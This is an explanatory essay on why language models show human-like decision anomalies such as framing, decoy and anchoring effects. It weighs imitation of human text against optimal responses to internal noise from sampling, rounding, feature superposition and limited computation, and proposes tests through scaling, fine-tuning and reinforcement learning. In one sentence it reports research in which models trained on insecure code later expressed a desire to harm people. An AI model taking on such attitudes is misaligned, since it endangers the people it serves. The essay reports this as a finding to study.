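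Temperature can't fully explain why the answers bunch together, because they do so even at a temperature of 1. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated answers from Claude Opus had 10 percent of the variability found among people, and those from GPT-5.2 had 72 percent. Kalai and colleagues reprint a test in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The cross-entropy argument therefore applies most directly to the pretrained model.

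Even a backbone only approximates its training text. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, but their argument for calibration doesn't require one. If a model gave a whole class of continuations too little probability, scaling them all up would lower its training loss, so training that has converged should have removed the error. The argument works better for a one-word choice than for a long answer, because errors build up as a model continues from its own output (*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, 2025).

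Predicting text is also different from predicting people. Few people have posted their answers to the epidemic problem online, and the text that follows it there is more likely to be a psychologist's explanation. A model that chooses as the students did must therefore have picked up the pattern some other way.

### Three routes from text to choice

People often explain their choices in writing, such as why they took a fixed-rate mortgage or why a doctor's figures frightened them out of an operation. A model could learn from thousands of such passages that people tend to be cautious after talk of saving lives and to gamble after talk of deaths, even if its training text didn't include the experiment. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models repeat common factual errors from their training text, and a common bias is no harder for them to repeat.

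How often something appears in text can affect a model's answer even when the question has one right answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 percent when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The result shows how strongly the training objective can shape an answer, though it isn't a copied human bias, since no person is known to count this way.

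A model can learn human choice anomalies from textbook descriptions of experiments. For example, after training on many accounts of the epidemic problem, it can continue the problem with the reported majority choice. This can happen even if the textbook calls that choice a mistake, because the training penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the next words. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies in this way. Their evidence comes from putting papers in the prompt and instructing the model to rely on them, so it doesn't establish what happens when a model is trained on the same papers.

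On the character route, the model infers who is speaking and then predicts what that person would choose. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary of the *persona selection model* describes the user as talking to a character in an AI-generated story. If that character is roughly human, it may have human attitudes to risk that no developer intended.

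These routes lead to different predictions. If a framing effect comes from textbooks, it should be strongest for the famous wording and numbers, and should follow the published result even where later experiments failed to repeat it. If it comes from ordinary writing, disguising the experiment should matter little, but changing the subject should matter more, since people write differently about money and surgery. If it comes from a character, telling the model to answer as a statistician or as a nervous investor should change the effect even when the problem is the same. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), which bears on this last prediction, gave models games with the same underlying structure but different stories, and found that the story could affect behavior more than an assigned persona did.

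None of these signs is conclusive alone. A model might learn from textbooks that people gamble when they face losses, then apply that rule to a story it has never seen. Bose (2026) raises this possibility in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* about a framing effect that appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A persona instruction such as "you are cautious" can also nearly tell the model which option to take. The cleanest test is to control the training text, either by leaving out descriptions of experiments or by training on calculations alone, as with the small model Arithmetic-GPT.

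### Why a predictor need not copy the average person

Text also contains careful experts, worked solutions and correct arithmetic, and a good predictor has to continue those correctly too. Which kind of writing it continues depends on the prompt. Suppose that ordinary writers choose the certain option 72 and 22 percent of the time in the two versions of the epidemic problem, and that careful writers, who notice that the versions are equivalent, choose it 60 percent of the time in both. If the prompt suggests an ordinary writer with probability *w*, the best prediction is a weighted average:

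P(certain) = w × (ordinary rate) + (1 − w) × 60%

The careful writers contribute nothing to the gap, so the gap is *w* times 50 points. With *w* at 0.5, the rates are 66 and 41 percent, a gap of 25 points. With *w* at 0.1, they are about 61 and 56 percent, a gap of 5 points.

If the model always gives the likelier answer, this gradual change becomes abrupt. The certain option is likelier in the lives-saved version at any value of *w*, but in the deaths version only when *w* is below about 0.26. Below that value, the model chooses the certain option in both versions and shows no framing effect. Above it, the model chooses the certain option only in the lives-saved version, a gap of 100 points. A slight change in the prompt, such as a more formal tone, could therefore make a complete framing effect appear or vanish without any change in the model.

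Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the ability of the people who wrote the text does not limit the model's ability. He gives the example of a list on the internet of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right would have to factor each product to predict what follows. One reader replied that nothing shows that real models can become that good at prediction, and that however capable a model becomes, output unlike anything its sources would write still counts as a prediction error.

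Even if a model can work out that the two epidemic programs are the same, it lowers its penalty by predicting whether the writer will notice, and by answering incoherently when he won't. A more capable model can answer coherently when the prompt calls for an expert, but training on prediction alone doesn't push it to do so elsewhere.

### A human policy without human noise

Imitation and noise can both be part of the explanation. Suppose someone has an imprecise sense of amounts, as in Khaw, Li and Woodford's model with *k* at 0.8. Offered $10 for certain or a coin flip for $22, she takes the $10, because she needs a prize of about $23.80 before gambling is worthwhile. Given her imprecision, this is the best policy, because it protects her against misjudging large numbers. If many people choose as she does and write about it, a language model that predicts them well will take the $10 too.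 But if the language model reads "$22" exactly, it doesn't need that protection, and it loses $1 on average each time, since the coin flip is worth $11.

The same would be true of selective integration, the policy of discounting whichever option is worse on a feature. The discount improves choices only when there is late noise, so a model that inherited it without the noise would choose less accurately. The model would have the anomaly because it imitates people, who have it because of noise. Its only benefit to the model would have been a lower pretraining loss.

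A model can also learn the variability in people's choices. If noise makes people choose the certain option 72 percent of the time rather than always, the model learns to give that option a probability of 72 percent, and the software draws an answer at random using that probability. The model's answers then vary from one attempt to the next, as people's do, even if nothing before the draw was random.

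This makes some similarities between GPT-4 and people hard to interpret. By the laws of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero. Ku and colleagues show that the sum computed from GPT-4's judgments deviates systematically from zero, as it does for people. When GPT-4 judges the same event repeatedly, its answers also vary most for events of intermediate probability and least for nearly certain or nearly impossible ones, as people's do. Noise inside GPT-4 might produce both patterns, but so might accurate prediction of people whose judgments are noisy.

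Yechiam and Tarabeih told models which of two equally valuable currencies people preferred. When following that preference did not reduce expected winnings, 37.5 percent followed it, compared with 17 percent when following it halved their expected winnings. This could mean that the models weigh copying against payoffs rather than copying regardless. But people's anomalies also shrink when one option is clearly better, as Farmer et al. found with the decoy effect, so the models could have learned this sensitivity by imitating people.

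### Objections

A framing effect that matches the human one is weak evidence that a model learned it from human text, because two systems can make the same choices when they face the same problem, as the noise-optimality explanation proposes. Stronger evidence would be a detail that only the training text could explain, such as an effect that appears with 600 patients, as in the original problem, and disappears with 640. Yudkowsky also argues that predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do. Imitation is compatible with this argument, since a model can reproduce a person's choices by different means.

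Another difficulty is that backbones don't always predict people's choices better than their post-trained versions do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 backbones with their post-trained versions. In bargaining and other games played over several rounds, the backbone's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. For choices between two lotteries, which are much closer to the epidemic problem, the post-trained versions predicted better by about two to one. If models learn to choose as people do during pretraining, the backbones should have done better on the lotteries too.

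Shapira and colleagues suggest that people follow theory's recommendations more closely in simple problems, and that post-training moves models in the same direction. A backbone that calculates poorly would then miss even the choices that people get right. Correlation also ignores exaggeration, so a model can score well by giving 99 percent wherever people give 60, provided its answers rise and fall with theirs. These replies preserve the imitation explanation, but they imply that real backbones are far from the perfect predictor in the worked example. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) adds another reason for caution, since it found that backbones' responses were brittle and that they gave many more invalid answers than post-trained models.

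Models also seem to overestimate how rational people are. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which models predicted that people would choose between gambles highly rationally. A model could still copy biases that it fails to predict, probably because forecasting what people will do and continuing a text in which someone chooses are different tasks. The model may have learned the second without being able to use it for the first. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure both in the same model and on the same problems.

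Models also differ from people in ways that might seem inconsistent with imitation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study in which people changed their ratings of a moral scenario after a small rewording changed its meaning, while models' ratings barely changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) adds that models can differ substantially from each other, even though developers train them on much of the same writing. Imitation could still explain these findings if imperfect predictors rely on surface wording and different post-training selects different characters.

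Such replies are too easy to make, because the internet contains nearly every possible answer from nearly every kind of person, and someone who can choose the relevant text afterwards can call any result imitation. The noise-optimality explanation has the same weakness when a researcher picks the prior after seeing the choices. Both explanations need predictions made in advance. For imitation, this means counting how often each choice follows each wording in the training text, then deriving the model's expected answers from those counts before asking it anything.

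## Where a language model could have internal noise

The noise-optimality explanation applies to a language model only if the model loses information between its input and its choice. This could happen even though a digital computer always gives the same result when it performs the same operations on the same numbers in the same order. A model could lose information when software draws its words at random, when the model rounds numbers, when its features share storage, when it represents quantities imprecisely, or when it answers after too little calculation.

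A source of noise supports the optimal-response explanation only if it acts before the model chooses, training could have adapted the model to it, and removing it would take substantial resources.

### Random sampling of words

The most visible randomness comes from sampling, in which software picks each word at random, weighted by the model's scores. If the answer is a single letter, the software picks it after the model has finished computing the scores, so the randomness doesn't corrupt any value the model uses. Sampling makes answers to the same prompt vary, but it can't explain why the scores favor A under one wording and B under another.

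Reinforcement learning could adapt a model to sampling, because it grades answers that the model sampled. The best adaptation is to widen the gap between the model's scores for good and bad answers. At a temperature of 1, widening the gap from 1 to 5 raises the chance of sampling the better answer from 73 to 99 percent. Selective integration helps only when something limits the strength of signals, and no similar limit stops a model from widening this gap. Lowering the temperature has the same effect without further training. Wang and Zhang did this and still found framing effects.

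Sampling matters more in long answers because each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next. An unlucky draw early in a chain of reasoning can skew everything after it, including the final choice. Always picking the most likely word removes this randomness too.

### Rounding

Even then, a model's output can change from run to run, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.008. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to round it up.

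The processors that run language models split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the number of processors and how many requests they handle together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that this grouping of requests is a primary reason models seem random to users.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always picking the most likely word. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, one of them, a reasoning model, gave different answers across the 12 combinations on more than 90 percent of a set of math problems, compared with 2.2 percent in a 32-bit format. On 30 competition problems, the model's accuracy varied between combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and did not vary in the 32-bit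 format.

Rounding matters much less for a one-word choice than these figures suggest. The answers diverged where two words were almost tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, while in another run "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. A long answer contains many near-ties, and a single different word can change everything that follows. When the model makes only one choice between two options, rounding can change the answer only if the model is almost indifferent between them.

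The underlying rounding errors are also tiny. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared results from two 16-bit formats and found correlations of at least 0.9999 in the layers studied. If we treat the disagreement as noise, the best weight *k* in the shrinkage formula is at least 0.9998, so the best correction would move an estimate at most 0.02 percent of the way toward the prior. A model trained in a 16-bit format could adapt to its rounding, but it would gain almost nothing.

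Switching to 32 bits doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues save memory by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits for the calculation. With this method, runs differed on fewer than 3.4 percent of problems, and memory use was 34 percent lower than with full 32-bit processing. Special software can make a model's output identical on every run, according to *Stochastic CHAOS*, but it repeats the same rounding errors rather than reducing them.

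### Why a fixed error can act like noise

An error that repeats exactly can have the same effect on the best policy as random noise. Suppose a model estimates the value of secondhand bicycles from their descriptions. It always values one $50 bicycle at $57 and one $52 bicycle at $46, so it gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked which is worth more. But across thousands of bicycles, its estimates are too high or too low with no pattern that it can detect. The model should therefore shrink its estimates toward the average, just as it would if the errors were new each time, because the shrinkage formula depends on how large the errors are across problems, not on whether they would recur.

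The rest of the network must be unable to predict the error. If the model valued every red bicycle $7 too high, training could teach it to subtract $7. A fixed error for each bicycle also can't produce a preference cycle, since it doesn't depend on what the bicycle is compared with.

Fixed errors are harder to detect than random ones. Repeating a question reveals sampling noise but not a fixed error, which may change if the question is reworded. A model that always gives the same answer may therefore still have the kind of internal noise that could explain incoherent choices.

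### Features that share dimensions

At each point in a text, a model holds a list of numbers called its hidden state. In the Llama and Mistral models that Cacioli studied, the list has 4,096 numbers, or dimensions. A common view is that the model represents a feature, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog", as a direction in this space. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. Researchers call this arrangement "superposition" and the traces "interference".

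In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show the trade-off with two features that share a single number. The first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number indicates the first feature and a negative number the second. The method fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and seem to be absent. If each feature is independently present on 5 percent of inputs, this happens on 0.25 percent of them. Storing only the first feature and assuming that the second is always absent would be wrong on 5 percent. Sharing causes fewer errors, but no later layer can recover whether a zero meant both features or neither.

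Training can also adapt a network to milder interference. Small networks trained to reproduce their inputs subtract a small amount from each reading and treat anything below zero as zero. If a network subtracts 0.2, interference of up to 0.2 disappears, but a true signal of 1 shrinks to 0.8. Like shrinkage, this correction biases real signals to reduce the effect of errors. These networks are good evidence that ordinary training can fit a network to its own internal errors, although reproducing an input is very different from choosing between medical programs.

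Ku and colleagues describe behavior that looks like interference in models that accept images as well as text. When these models describe several objects, they sometimes mix up their features, much as a person might misremember a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. The potential for interference between the objects' features predicts how often this happens.

Interference between features could make the value a model assigns to one option depend on which others are present, as decoy effects and preference cycles require. But the interference would also have to push choices in a consistent direction, and there is no reason to expect accidental overlap between features to favor the option that beats a decoy. A policy that training had fitted to the interference might favor that option, so it matters whether a bias comes from the interference itself or from a learned response to it.

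Reducing interference requires a larger model. If a model fits 40,960 equally strong features into 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.015, where identical directions overlap by 1. Doubling the number of dimensions lowers this minimum only to about 0.010, and roughly quadruples the size of a layer that turns one hidden state into another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the prediction error of small networks whose features share dimensions heavily falls roughly in inverse proportion to network width. Shi and colleagues note that measurements on language models fit this pattern, but that its cause in those models is not yet established. Interference still meets the three conditions better than sampling or rounding does, because it occurs before the choice, training can adapt to it, and removing it takes a much larger model.

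### Imprecise numbers

Khaw, Li and Woodford's account of risk aversion assumes that people perceive amounts imprecisely. Cacioli looked for something similar in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by comparing their hidden states for numbers from 1 to 1,000. Much as in people's sense of number, the distance between two hidden states depended on the ratio of the numbers rather than their difference, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200.

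Cacioli suggests that models learn this from the frequency of numbers in text, where small numbers are much more common than large ones. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of whole numbers fell with size, roughly as a power law. If he is right, the models adapted to their training text, not to payoffs. He did not test this explanation by training models on text with different number frequencies.

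A compressed scale can still be precise, since the logarithm of 600 identifies 600 exactly unless something adds noise to it. When Cacioli asked Llama to compare two numbers in ordinary digits, the form used in most choice problems, it was right 99.9 percent of the time. Its results looked more like a blurred sense of number when the amounts were in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". It was then right about 75 percent of the time when the amounts differed by 5 percent and 89 percent when one was three times the other. Mistral was right only half the time with digits, because it favored one answer position whatever the numbers were.

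*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used probes, small programs trained to read information from a hidden state. The best probes recovered the exact number more than 90 percent of the time in most layers of six models. Models split long numbers into several tokens, and probes reading the last token recovered these numbers well for up to three tokens, then quickly got worse. A probe can fail even if the hidden state still contains the information. In Shi and colleagues' example of two features sharing one number, the best linear probe captures only half of each feature's variation, while a simple nonlinear probe captures almost all of it if the features are rare.

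Models therefore seem to read numbers such as 200 and 600 precisely, and to make more of their errors when using them. In one test by Štefánik and colleagues, a model answered only 5.9 percent of division problems correctly, but a probe found the correct result in at least one layer for 94 percent of the problems the model got wrong. The test is generous because a success in any layer counts. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in smaller models, where probes of the hidden states were right more often than the models' own answers when comparing numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Even GPT-4.1 makes many mistakes on such comparisons.

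A loss of information after the model has worked out the answer resembles late noise. But fine-tuning that also trained the hidden states to represent comparisons improved most models' answers, so training can prevent at least some of this information loss. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) traces some arithmetic errors to imprecision in the models' initial representations of numbers and finds that correcting them improves accuracy. For amounts written in digits, a calculator would remove most of the problem.

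### Too little computation

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 32 in the Llama model above, so it can do only a fixed amount of calculation before an immediate answer. Even a choice between two simple gambles takes two multiplications and a comparison. Ku and colleagues report that models made noisy choices between gambles when they answered at once, and sometimes ignored the probabilities completely. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they chose almost perfectly rationally. This result is from 2024 and may not hold for current models' immediate answers.

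Štefánik and colleagues found layers that moved the model's result away from the right answer. Leaving them out improved multiplication and division in four of six cases, so adding more layers would not fix every error.

Another experiment that Ku and colleagues describe illustrates how a model might adapt to limited computation. GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely series of words. If most messages are ordinary, a model that can only partly decode one will be right more often if it guesses a likely sentence, just as it would be closer on average if it moved a blurred price toward the usual price. But training on text would teach a model to favor likely sentences anyway, so the result fits imitation too.

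A model can reduce the error caused by too little computation by writing out its reasoning, which takes time and money but doesn't require a new model. Too little computation is therefore a plausible source of noise in quick answers, and a weaker one in models that reason at length before they choose.

### Does reading in order make bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that some biases are unavoidable even without noise. They claim that causal masking, which lets each word in a language model draw only on itself and the words before it, forces both primacy (extra influence for whatever comes first) and anchoring.

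The argument concerns attention, the process by which a model collects information from earlier words. At each word, the model divides a total weight of 1 among that word and the ones before it. Wu and colleagues add up the weight each word receives from itself and all later words. If every word in a four-word text spreads its weight evenly, the first word receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, per layer, while the last receives 1/4.

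They make three assumptions: some word gives positive attention to an earlier one, no word attends to a later one, and the output depends on both the content and the position of words. From these they derive three theorems:

- Reversing the order of the input changes the output for at least one input.
- An anchor that comes before a question always affects the answer.
- Removing order effects exactly, by averaging the model's answers over every possible order of *n* items, takes a number of runs that grows as *n* factorial.

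The proof of the first theorem starts from the claim that earlier positions always receive more total attention. This is true when attention is spread evenly, but it doesn't follow from the assumptions. Suppose the second and third words of a three-word text both give all their attention to the second. The second word then receives 2 and the first receives only 1, from itself. The theorem itself follows almost directly from the assumption that position matters, and it is weaker than its name suggests. A model must respond to word order to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", but it could still treat a list of options the same way in any order. The theorem would also hold for a model that always favored the last option.

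The anchoring proof has a more serious gap. Attention to the anchor adds something to the hidden state at the question, and Wu and colleagues conclude that some of this must reach the answer. But later layers can cancel what attention adds or leave it unused. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one with information about the question and the other with the anchor. If the last layer uses only the first number, the anchor has no effect on the answer, however much attention it received. Experiments that found no anchoring on facts the models knew suggest that this can happen in practice.

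Wu and colleagues also estimate that a typical model's answer must carry at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor (a nat is a unit of information). They call this estimate rough, but it is impossible in their experiment, because each anchor was either high or low, and learning which of two values occurred provides at most 0.69 nats.

The third theorem is correct about averaging over every order, which takes 3,628,800 runs for ten items but only two for a choice between two options. An approximate average takes far fewer runs. By Wu and colleagues' formula, an error of 0.01 needs at most 2,500 randomly chosen orders, though they put the number at about 10,000. Software can also sort the items alphabetically before the model sees them. This makes the output the same for every original order in a single run, although the model might still favor whatever comes first in the alphabet.

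Wu and colleagues gave 12 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period 200 anchoring questions each, and placed the anchor in one of eight sentences. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor came later. An exponential curve explained 89 percent of the variation, compared with 81 percent for a power law and 74 percent for a straight line. They left one of the models, Mistral-Large, out of the fit, and the curve predicted an anchoring rate of 40.1 percent for it, close to the 38.4 percent they observed.

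The fit describes how anchoring fades with position in these models, but it doesn't show that anchoring is unavoidable. The exponential shape is an extra assumption about attention, since evenly spread attention gives a different curve. Models could also learn to weight early sentences more heavily because writers tend to put important information first. Imitation would then explain the same decline.

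Wu and colleagues also tested 289 people, who showed stronger anchoring when the anchor came before the background information than after it. They report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their reported averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, outside that range. The prediction also relies heavily on a scaling constant taken from earlier anchoring experiments, because the part derived from language models contributes a factor of only about 0.05.

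Although the proofs don't establish that bias is unavoidable, architecture could still cause some anomalies, which would be a third kind of explanation besides imitation and noise. Causal masking is a fixed rule about which words can influence which, so it doesn't lose information at random or depend on what people wrote. A model that reads a background story before a question has to process the story without knowing what the question will be. Putting the question first would change that, but more precise arithmetic wouldn't. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting biases as a sensible use of limited resources. Their account resembles noise optimality, but the limit is on the order of processing rather than its accuracy. Causal masking also explains the reversal in the epidemic problem poorly, because both versions present the same two programs in the same order.

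## What each explanation predicts under scaling, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for biases in language models, attributes those biases to statistical correlations in training data, and human biases to evolution and limited resources. This is close to the imitation explanation, but the benchmark's experiments measure and partly correct the biases without testing that explanation. A test needs a situation in which imitation and optimal response to internal noise would lead to different results. Developers create such situations whenever they enlarge a model, fine-tune it on new examples or train it for reward.

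### Larger models

If a larger model has less internal noise, noise optimality predicts a smaller anomaly. In the secondhand bicycle example, suppose the values within each shop have a standard deviation of $10, and the buyer sees the same bicycle first in a shop with an average of $40 and then in one with an average of $80. Her estimate gives the shop's average a weight of 1 − *k*, so her two estimates differ by $40 × (1 − *k*).

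| Noise (standard deviation) | Weight on the shop's average | Gap between her two estimates | Typical error with shrinkage | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.50 | $20.00 | $7.07 | $10.00 |
| $5 | 0.20 | $8.00 | $4.47 | $5.00 |
| $2.50 | 0.06 | $2.35 | $2.43 | $2.50 |

Halving the noise from $10 to $5 cuts the gap by 60 percent, and halving it again cuts the gap by about 70 percent. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, likewise suggests that more precise representations in the brain may make people's choices more consistent.

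The prediction is accurate only if each kind of noise is measured well. The decoy effect grows with noise in calculation and shrinks with noise in comparison, so a larger model that compared better but calculated no better could show a larger decoy effect and still be responding optimally to its noise.

Testing several anomalies together can distinguish the two explanations better than testing one. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman) traces three habits to limits on information processing: judging outcomes against a reference point, making different choices from the same options, and repeating earlier choices. If a language model has these habits for the same reason, they should all weaken as its capacity grows. If it learned them by imitation, the strength of each depends on how often it appears in text, so there is no reason for them to weaken together.

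Imitation predicts that larger backbones will make choices closer to the human rates, whether the smaller ones start above or below them. If one small backbone shows a 20-point gap on the epidemic problem and another shows a 90-point gap, their larger successors should both come closer to the students' 50 points, provided the software samples at a temperature of 1. An anomaly that grows with size until it reaches the human level is therefore good evidence for imitation. If the anomaly instead falls well below that level, that is evidence against imitation, unless the larger model has come to imitate more careful writers.

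A larger model may be better at recognizing that a question sounds like an exam, and may answer as a careful writer would. Researchers can test for that exception by putting the same problem in what looks like a casual forum thread. If the exception holds, the framing effect should return there, whereas lower noise would shrink the effect in both settings.

The architectural rule that each word can draw only on earlier words applies however many parameters a model has. A bias that depends on this rule should therefore be about as strong in large models as in small ones, and should change when the order of the text changes. Marks and colleagues attribute some odd mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the limited capabilities of the underlying model. Those mistakes should instead become less common in larger models, as should anomalies that depend on noise.

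### Fine-tuning on coherent choices

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on thousands of choices by people who give the same answer to both versions of every problem. If the model learned the anomaly by imitating human text, the new examples should remove it with no loss of accuracy, because they replace the pattern it learned with a consistent one.

If models imitate human incoherence, fine-tuning on coherent answers should also make it disappear from problems the examples didn't cover. Marks and colleagues propose that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. They use this to explain why models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people, and why this didn't happen when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. By the same reasoning, training on coherent answers about money should make a model more coherent about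 medicine. The effect should be smaller if each training prompt says "answer both versions alike", because the answers then show only that the character follows instructions. The noise explanation gives no reason to expect that instruction to matter.

Under noise optimality, training on coherent examples should produce little lasting improvement in coherence while the noise remains. The model still has to infer from noisy information which answer a coherent person would give, and its best guess depends partly on the context. A buyer trained on the true values of bicycles might memorize those values, but she would still make the smallest errors on new bicycles by estimating halfway between her impression and the shop's average, so the anomaly would return.

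Developers could train the anomaly out by penalizing any difference between a model's answers to two versions of a problem. Under noise optimality, this would make the model less accurate. When the buyer's noise is $10, for example, ignoring the shop raises her typical error from about $7 to $10. Tsetsos and colleagues found that discarding weaker evidence protects choices against late noise, so forcing a chooser with enough late noise to weigh all the evidence fully would also lower its accuracy. If the developers then dropped the penalty and trained the model for reward, the anomaly should return under noise optimality but not under imitation.

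A drop in accuracy could also come from fine-tuning damaging the model's other skills, so the experiment needs a second model that gets the same amount of fine-tuning on examples with the anomaly left in. It also needs a model with enough noise for the drop to be noticeable. At $2.50 of noise, ignoring the shop adds only about 7 cents to the buyer's typical error, which an experimenter would probably miss.

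### Reinforcement learning for checkable results

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behavior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out where such training leads if it succeeds completely. The final probability of an answer *x* is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. With only two answers, the new odds of the first against the second are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

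Reinforcement learning reduces a copied anomaly only where the anomaly lowers the reward. For example, a model might copy the students' rates of choosing the certain option, which were 72 percent when outcomes were described as lives saved and 22 percent when they were described as deaths. If the reward is the number of lives saved, both programs earn 200 on average, so training leaves the odds and the 50-point gap unchanged. If the gamble instead earns β more reward than the certain option, the rates fall to about 49 and 9 percent, a gap of 39 points. With an advantage of 4β, they fall to about 4.5 and 0.5 percent.

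Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and the reward doesn't determine how to divide it between answers that tie. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. The formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

Noise optimality predicts that training on reward will preserve the anomaly wherever it helps, and could create it in a system that never saw a human choice. *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2021) shows an anomaly arising this way in an agent that is not a language model. The agent faced three gambles at a time. At each step it could make a noisy calculation of one gamble's value, compare two probabilities or two payoffs, or choose a gamble.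 It earned 1 for picking the best gamble and −1 for any other, minus a small penalty for each calculation or comparison. After 3 million training samples, it showed a decoy effect and earned more than a version that could only value each gamble separately.

The size of the effect is less impressive than its existence, because Chen and colleagues adjusted the noise and costs until the agent's choices resembled people's. Depending on these settings, the effect ranged from zero to more than 0.43, compared with averages of 0.17 and 0.14 in two experiments on people. They set calculation noise to 4 to match one human experiment and 0.5 to match another. They also gave the agent the ability to compare gambles, so it only had to learn when to use it. A test on a language model would need to vary both human text and noise.

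An optimal response to noise should also change with the inputs a system expects, as in the efficient coding that Summerfield and Tsetsos discuss. Suppose developers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model, one mostly on small amounts of money and one mostly on large amounts. If the model's anomalies are an optimal response to noise, they should become different in the two copies, even though neither copy saw any new human choices. If the anomalies are imitated, they should differ only if they reduced reward more in one training set than in the other.

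The effect of architecture needs to be tested separately. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests a possible method, although it studies perception rather than incoherent choice. It describes two simple changes, to the agent's architecture and to its training environment, under which the primate-like behavior did not emerge. A similar experiment on a choice anomaly could change the architecture while keeping the reward and data fixed.

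### Reward from human raters

Human ratings can reward an anomaly directly. Suppose raters share the students' preferences and compare two answers to the epidemic problem, one recommending the certain option and the other the gamble. A common kind of reward model sets the difference between two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. The answer recommending the certain option then scores 0.94 higher than the other when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and 1.27 lower when they are described as deaths.

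By the formula above, with β at 1, a perfectly coherent model that chose each option half the time would end up at 72 and 22 percent after training. A model that began at 72 and 22 percent would end up at about 87 and 7 percent, widening its gap from 50 to 80 points. Both results hold whether or not the model has any internal noise.

Developers may mistake this bias for random disagreement among raters and train the model on framing effects as if these were real preferences. Korbak and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other only 68 percent of the time in one study and 72 percent in another. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns of the same mistake in methods that infer people's preferences from their choices.

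### Three further tests

**Adding noise.** Both explanations predict that adding random numbers to a fully trained model's hidden states should mostly make its choices more random. *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* describes simulations in which noise in the initial reading of the options caused errors equally in both directions but no systematic reversals. If the added noise makes a model answer at random a fifth of the time, rates of 72 and 22 percent become 67.6 and 27.6 percent, and the gap shrinks from 50 to 40 points.

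The two explanations make different predictions for a model that continues to train for reward while the noise remains. Noise optimality predicts that the anomaly will grow as the policy adapts, while imitation gives no reason for it to grow. But growth would show only that a model can adapt to noise, not that its original anomaly arose that way. A more direct test is to reduce the noise the model already has and then train it further, which should shrink the original anomaly if noise optimality is correct.

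Where the noise enters also matters. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes general lapses, in which someone gives an unintended response, from noise in the estimates that people compare before responding. Distorting the estimates can't prevent lapses, so researchers should add noise to the estimates rather than to the responses. In people, researchers can use natural variation in noise instead. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* links moment-to-moment changes in the precision of brain signals to changes in risk attitudes, though this link doesn't show what would happen if an experimenter changed the noise.

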